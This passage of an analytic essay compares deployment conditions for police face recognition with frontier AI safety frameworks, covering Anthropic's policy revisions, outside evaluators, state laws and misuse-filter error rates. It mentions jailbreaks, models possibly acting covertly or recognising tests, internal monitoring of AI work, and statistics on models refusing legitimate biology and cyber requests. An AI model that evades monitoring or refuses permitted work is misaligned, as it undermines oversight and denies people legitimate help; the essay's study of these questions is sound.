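The trial's legal basis was also in dispute. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's privacy assessment the day the trial became public, and warned that she had not approved it. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval. The city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab,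 argued that the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably the "most high risk" algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

No public evidence shows that the system met the 2019 condition. Axon had declined to name its supplier, which turned out to be Corsight. Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software with fixed cameras in England, but Axon's board wanted evidence from body cameras. The Cambridge team also found a significant difference between ethnic groups.

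Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* reported that the trial's stated aim was to assess feasibility and functionality, so it was not set up to settle the question either. Withholding the matches from officers was a good precaution, because a false alert could not lead them to stop anyone. Reviewers could count the false alerts afterwards, but they could not count the listed people the cameras missed without knowing who had walked past, and Edmonton would have needed volunteers to know that. A fault also stopped the matching for a week. In April 2026 the police had not yet issued their report on the trial.

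### Does passing the test make the use acceptable?

Some critics think setting an accuracy condition concedes too much. An institution that promises not to use face recognition until it works equally well for everyone seems to imply that it may use the technology afterwards.

In April 2018 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP urged Axon's new board to rule out live face recognition on body cameras altogether. "No policy or safeguard can mitigate these risks sufficiently well", they wrote in the letter, which Upturn, one of the signatories, published. They gave four main reasons:

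- People would be less willing to speak and assemble freely, especially at protests.
- The technology would always misidentify some innocent people, and an armed officer's mistake could be fatal.
- These errors would probably fall more heavily on some races and on one sex.
- An alert could make an officer see a person as more dangerous than they are, and use more force than the situation requires.

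Better software weakens the second and third reasons. It doesn't weaken the first and may strengthen it, because a protester has more to fear from a camera that recognises her reliably. The fourth applies to correct alerts as well as false ones. A person on Edmonton's list with an old "violent" flag could face a frightened officer even if the software identified him correctly.

The letter is less convincing as a case against every use of live recognition. Live recognition will inevitably make some errors, but so do officers who look for a wanted person from memory or a photograph, so the number and consequences of the errors matter. A short search for a missing child doesn't threaten free assembly the way scanning a protest does. The coalition's argument is strongest against the product it addressed, which would put continuous identification on armed officers wherever they went.

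Axon's board can answer the objection because it treated equal accuracy as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. It also wanted clear evidence of benefits and an open democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted the technology, and it left open whether use on body cameras could ever be justified.

That reply is logically sound, but it depends on someone making the second decision. Most press coverage of the board's report concerned the accuracy condition. By 2025 the board's former chair was outside the company, and Axon was citing better accuracy as a reason to proceed. An institution can reduce the risk of skipping the second decision by writing it into the condition and naming who will make it.

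Virginia's expired law partly did this by including limits that did not depend on accuracy. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* barred the State Police from using the software to track an identified person in public in real time, or citing a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* argued that the bill should also have stopped police from identifying people because they took part in lawful activity, as a Washington law did.

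### A model clause for a live watchlist

The following clause is for a police force that wants to use fixed cameras to look for wanted people. The figures are illustrative, and a force looking for missing children would need different ones.

1. The force may use the software only for purposes and places that its elected overseers have approved after public consultation. They may refuse approval even if the software passes every test below.
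2. The watchlist may contain no more than 2,000 images.
3. At the match threshold in use, the FPIR must be no higher than 1 in 12,500 and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) no lower than 80%. Each limit applies separately to Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.
4. A laboratory that the regulator chooses must test the same software version on the same type of camera, with watchlist photos like those the force uses. At least 600 volunteers from each group must walk past three times, with every group spread evenly across days and places.
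5. A group passes only if the test shows with 95% confidence that its true rates meet both limits. The laboratory must allow for repeated errors by the same person.
6. If the limits conflict, the FPIR limit comes first. The force may not lower the threshold below the FPIR limit to reach the required TPIR. If no threshold meets both limits for every group, the force may not use the software.
7. If the test does not show that the groups' TPIRs are within 5 percentage points of each other, the supplier must investigate and report to the regulator within six months. Making the software worse for any group does not count as a remedy.
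8. The laboratory must publish the number of people, the errors and the confidence intervals for each group, whether or not the software passes. It must also report results by age.
9. Approval lasts 12 months. It ends sooner if anyone changes the software, the type of camera or the threshold, or lengthens the watchlist beyond the limit. The force may not resume use until the software passes a new test.
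10. The force must record whether each alert was correct. If there are at least ten alerts about a group in three months and most are false, the force must stop using the software until the regulator has reviewed it.
11. If the force breaks any of these rules, the regulator must order it to stop and publish the reasons. The force must tell anyone whom officers stopped because of an unauthorised search.

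The FPIR limit in item 3 comes from the earlier calculation for 50% precision, with a TPIR of 80% instead of 89%. It assumes that 1 in 10,000 passers-by from each group is on the list. Item 10 is there because the real share may be lower, which would make more of the alerts false.

In 2024, police lowered the threshold for the national database because they wanted more leads. Under item 9, they could not do that without a new test.

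The laboratory can measure such a low FPIR by using a test list of 200,000 images, a hundred times the permitted length, if it first confirms that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list. The limit for the longer list is then 0.8%. With 600 volunteers in a group, the software passes for that group if no more than one of them sets off a false alert. If 1 in 2,000 people would set off a false alert, the software has about a 96% chance of passing for each group and an 80% chance of passing for all six. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing for all six falls to 46%, so a supplier needs software that is comfortably better than the limit.

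The test needs 3,600 volunteers, nine times as many as the National Physical Laboratory used. Forces with the same software, cameras and settings could share the cost. Adding age groups to item 3 would protect young and old people better, but each extra group would need its own volunteers.

The Corsight software that the laboratory tested would probably have failed at Essex's threshold of 55. Black women's estimated FPIR was 0.83% with 180,000 images, already above the 0.8% that the clause allows with 200,000. At a threshold of 63, the software raised no false alerts, but its overall TPIR was only 83.1% in good conditions. On live cameras, the Cambridge team had measured a TPIR of about 51% even at 55. Under this clause, Essex would have had to wait for better software or better images.

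## Conditional deployment commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks

The companies that build the most advanced AI models set their own deployment conditions in their safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have met them. By contrast, a police force that buys face recognition software from a supplier can at least refuse it.

In a basic if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, it will not deploy the model, and in some cases will not train it further, until stated safeguards are in place. The developer can make this promise before the dangerous ability exists, and has to put the safeguards in place only when a model requires them. But someone must be able to tell when a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

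Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's revisions show what happens to a conditional deployment commitment as models approach its thresholds.

### The 2023 pause commitment and its first revisions

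The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

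After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found a few lapses, listed in the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin for further scaling. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much more dangerous.

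Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin, because the science of testing was too immature to support one. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was an improvement because it put the burden of proof on the developer. But it also made compliance harder for outsiders to check than it would be with a fixed test, because a safety case can be more or less convincing and Anthropic decided whether its own was convincing enough.

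After these changes, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### The precautionary activation of May 2025

That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but it could no longer rule it out, so it acted as if the model had.

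The main safeguards against misuse are classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers.

The activation is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Uncertainty counted against release without safeguards, as it does in an equivalence test of face recognition software. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

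The uncertainty persisted. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

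Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that May. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That may be right, but the company relaxed part of the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, without needing a regulator's approval.

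### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up the general promise to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Anthropic could take precautions when in doubt, but its doubts made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
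- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would need. RAND, a research institute, has defined security levels for model weights, and considers the highest, SL5, "currently not possible".

These rested on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the structure's purpose.

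Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Standing | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Anthropic plans to do this whatever its competitors do | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse; publish a Risk Report every three to six months; publish a roadmap of safety goals |
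| Anthropic will do this if its competitors are in a specified position | Delay developing and deploying a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until its safeguards match its competitors' |
| Anthropic recommends this to the industry, without promising to do it alone | Protect models against well-resourced attackers, roughly to RAND's SL4; prevent even a chief executive from misusing them; argue strongly that models will not cause a catastrophe on their own |

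The difference between the first and third rows is clearest for novel biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding, because the safeguards would have to withstand the well-funded team itself.

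The promises that depend on competitors cover three situations:

1. Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay until it can.
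3. A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here refers only to the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that reached a biological threshold alone would not trigger either promise to delay.

Even for highly capable models, the most likely situation falls between the first two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare. The second promise no longer applies if even one frontier competitor has weak safeguards, so neither promise requires Anthropic to wait in a close race with such a company.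 Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would make that decision itself.

### What counts as enough, and who decides

Anthropic now asks for an argument, which it sets out in its Risk Reports, rather than listing the controls that future models will need. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, the section on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) rests on eight claims. Two of these are that models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour without Anthropic noticing. The report also lists reasons the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

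This is more informative than a pass mark on a poor test, and readers can challenge individual steps. But words like "unlikely" leave a lot to judgement, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, only when the argument depends heavily on marginal risk. A marginal risk argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it.

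### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

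Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's policy change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

Karnofsky's point answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but not the charge that it misled people, because readers could reasonably have taken the promise as firm even though the small print allowed Anthropic to revise it. The collective action argument may show that a pause by one company would do little good, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A commitment to pause matters most when competition would put a company that pauses at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw the commitment at that point, outsiders should give it less weight from the start.

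Anthropic's account of what had worked also somewhat weakens the case for the change. Anthropic says the old policy succeeded because staff had to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure through public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bounty hunters. It compared its automated system with bounty programmes run between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal had a deadline and a stated comparison, and many fairness conditions do not have both. This early result is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

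### Reaching the threshold for automated AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. The danger is that AI systems could speed up their own improvement until every other risk arrives faster than people can prepare for it.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, since doubling researchers' output need not double the rate of progress.

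Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, "effective" scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve that 81-fold increase in one year.

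The July revision also specifies that the threshold is not met if automation doubles the pace of research while other factors, such as a chip shortage, halve it. Progress then continues at its old rate, even though AI is doing much of the work. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might simply continue.

The August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. If that factor is a ratio of rates of progress, it would give an effective scale-up of 9^1.97 ≈ 76 in the example, compared with 81 at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident which side of the threshold such a result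 falls on.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic made the announcement on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its public share offering. A day earlier, in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its conclusion in the prospectus on the overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

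Forecasts can anticipate acceleration, while benchmark results show it only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admits that it has before failed to recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the prospectus does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It would have to delay only in one of the two competitive situations described earlier. Its plans for when the threshold is met include ambitious security research, closer testing of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development work and searches it for suspicious acts by people or AI systems. The policy applies the term "highly capable" to a model that crosses the threshold, but the November announcement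 concerned a trend and future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) use the same if-then form. Both companies revise these documents, so the comparison applies only to those versions.

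| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the condition | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" in areas that include weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research |
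| What satisfies it | Planned safeguards and a published risk argument | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, before deployment for High and also during development for Critical | A safety case that the risk is acceptable, with recommended levels of security |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
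| What allows an exception | Most promises to delay depend on competitors | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

OpenAI's version stays closest to the original form because it requires adequate safeguards before a model with High capability is deployed. OpenAI can make an exception, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, much as Anthropic now does with its more ambitious measures.

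All three companies leave the decision to insiders and let them take competitors into account. A buyer of face recognition software would find it odd if a supplier could relax an accuracy limit because a rival had sold something worse. The case for such an exception is stronger for catastrophic risks, because withholding one more model may protect very few people if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But each company can then use the others to justify its own deployment, and total risk can rise even though every company considers its own contribution small.

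### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

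On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model, so most users could have the stronger model for ordinary work.

Anthropic's policy did not require this sequence of a dangerous ability, a restriction, new safeguards and then a release, although it resembles an if-then commitment. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, so Mythos Preview had not failed a hacking test under the policy, and Fable 5 did not have to pass one. Anthropic used its own discretion both to restrict Mythos Preview and to end the restriction. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on 2 April, had made that discretion explicit by confirming that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it.

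The policy did cover other risks, and required Anthropic to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic must now also publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. That analysis must cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research, but need not cover hacking. Under the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, by contrast, a strong enough hacking ability would itself trigger the condition.

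The months in between still helped by giving the selected organisations time to repair their software before the public got a model of this class. Whether the safeguards were adequate in June depends on two error rates for which the policy set no limit: how often they let a dangerous request through, and how often they divert a legitimate one, such as a request from someone defending a network.

### Outside evaluators

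Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The Trust can also request a review in other cases. Reviewers publish their views on the report's argument and redactions, but the company makes the final decision.

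METR's recent work shows how much an outsider can add. It saw private data, recalculated the acceleration and publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic might have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, but readers can't fully retrace how it reached those conclusions.

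Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, including METR. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

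An embedded evaluator is harder to mislead than one who sees only a finished report. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these evaluators work under agreements with the companies they examine. The evaluators can warn the public about a release but cannot stop it.

### State laws and Amodei's proposal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028,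 as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make it harder for a developer to operate without a framework or to hide an incident. But the developer still writes most of the deployment condition, so publishing a framework is not the same as meeting a threshold set by someone else. The document that matters legally may also differ from the developer's best-known one. Anthropic handles these requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and does not design its Responsible Scaling Policy to cover every legal duty.

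In November 2026, Amodei proposed laws to fill the gaps in the voluntary commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the proposal, government agencies could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not be used to help improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days.

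The power to block would restore the original if-then commitment, but for every company and with the government deciding. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its own promise, since a rule that binds everyone removes the fear of falling behind alone. But an agency would still face the other problem Anthropic identified, which is ambiguous evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, and a company fighting a ban would have an incentive to exploit that ambiguity.

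Anthropic has taken some smaller steps by itself. According to Slashdot, it delayed the main training run for its next model from November until January, by six weeks or more, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to require. These steps have drawbacks for Anthropic, but it chose their length and can end them.

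Critics distrust the proposal for different reasons. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern. Others worry that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an earlier Anthropic plan would have let Congress override state laws only with a federal system at least as strict. The plan also included a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose a lenient one. But after a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave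 states free to go further in most areas.

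## Applying the same procedure to a frontier AI deployment condition

Suppose the developer of a frontier model promises not to release it "until misuse safeguards work reliably for all users". This promise leaves open most of the questions that Axon's board left open in 2019, including which failures count and who will run the test. The steps used for face recognition can settle these questions, but passing the resulting test will prove less than it would for a police camera.

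### The errors and who bears them

The filter, a classifier that screens requests and answers, can miss a request from someone who wants to cause serious harm or flag a legitimate one.

A miss can harm anybody, including people who have never used the model. A false alarm harms the person who made the request and anyone who would have benefited from their work. "For all users" therefore means something different for each error. If the filter catches fewer weapons requests in Swahili than in English, Swahili speakers are in no more danger than anyone else, but the whole public is less safe. The public needs a floor on detection in every language, and equality above that floor protects nobody. False alarms do raise a question of fairness between users, because the members of a group with many of them bear the cost. (Some safeguards protect users from harming themselves. There the users bear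 the misses too.)

For biological weapons, missing a dangerous request ranks as the most serious error because nobody can undo an epidemic. The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. If the filter on a Claude Fable model sends a harmless request to a weaker model, the user loses some quality but still gets a reply. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also removes users who consistently try to jailbreak its models, so a false alarm that counted towards removal would do far more harm.

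Misuse filters face a difficulty that face recognition doesn't, because whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same question, and a filter that has only the text must treat them alike. The impossibility theorems didn't constrain Idemia's software on the laboratory's photos because it made no errors on them, but a misuse filter can't avoid errors unless the developer also knows something about the user.

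### How often a block is right

Take ten million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It then stops 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is

950 / (950 + 50,000) ≈ 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes, a precision of 1.9%. By the formula Long uses for decisions under uncertainty, blocking at this precision can still be worthwhile on average if a miss is at least 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would dispute that it is when a miss could help someone make a biological weapon and a false alarm means a weaker answer. But the same precision would be far too low to justify reporting users to the police.

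Now suppose that professional biologists send another ten million requests, and only 1 in 100,000 of theirs is harmful.

| | General users | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.19% |

The impossibility results apply here because the filter's output is yes or no and the two groups have different base rates. The developer could keep a promise of equal detection, false alarm rates and precision for both groups only with a filter that raised no false alarms. Raising biologists' precision to 1.9% at the same detection rate would require cutting their false alarm rate to 0.05%, a tenth of everyone else's.

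Nobody knows the real base rates of harmful requests. Professionals ask about pathogens more often than other people do, usually for good reasons, but some of their requests are harmful too. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) covers a collection of misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. If a larger share of biologists' requests than of other people's were harmful, the gap in precision would reverse.

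A second, more careful check on blocked requests raises precision, as human review is supposed to do in a police search. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a two-stage system. Suppose the second stage clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 2% of the harmful requests. Among general users, 2,500 false alarms and 931 correct blocks remain, so precision rises to 27%, while misses rise from 50 to 69. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the higher precision justifies the 19 additional misses.

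### Legitimate requests that safeguards refuse

The example assumed the same false alarm rate for both groups, but the rate seems to be much higher for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filters wrongly blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set written by experts. If a filter blocked 26% of the biologists' legitimate requests in the example, only about 1 block in 27,000 would be correct. Test questions aren't real traffic, so the true gap could be smaller. The researchers also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to defeat, and concluded that the mistakes came mainly from the classifiers' limited ability, which better classifiers could overcome.

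An average over all users can hide a gap between groups of users. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described safeguards that triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In August, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biologist would have met the filter almost every time, even though a mathematician might never have noticed it.

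An update that month reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. It mostly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic deliberately blocks these "dual-use" questions, whose answers could serve good or harmful ends, and counts a false positive only when the filter catches something outside its intended scope. Blocking a virologist's legitimate question is therefore not a false positive under that definition, and a ceiling on false positives would not help her.

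The definition matters in cybersecurity too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards in its coding tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. That change may be sensible, since defenders need to find weaknesses before they can fix them, but it means the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's filters still trigger more readily than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking.

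Models also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. In June 2026, Anthropic found in tests of its coding tool that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. This could come from better judgement, greater caution or both.

*BioFirewall* (2026) has figures that help separate the two. It gave models toxin and harmless sequences to screen, and counted how often each model refused to engage.

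| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 |

The ratio is the factor by which a refusal raises the odds that the sequence is a toxin. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many harmless sequences. The invented filter's precision was only 1.9%, even with a ratio of 190. At the same base rate, a ratio of 11.5 would mean that about 1 refusal in 870 was correct. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing and let every toxin through, so it would have ranked first under a condition that limited only wrongful refusals.

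These figures describe how models respond to requests to screen a sequence, not to requests for help with a weapon. *BioFirewall* also found that the measured detection rate changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether refusals were counted as warnings or excluded, so a deployment condition has to specify how the tester will count refusals.

### Differences between languages

In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that models' safety training can become less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training text. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

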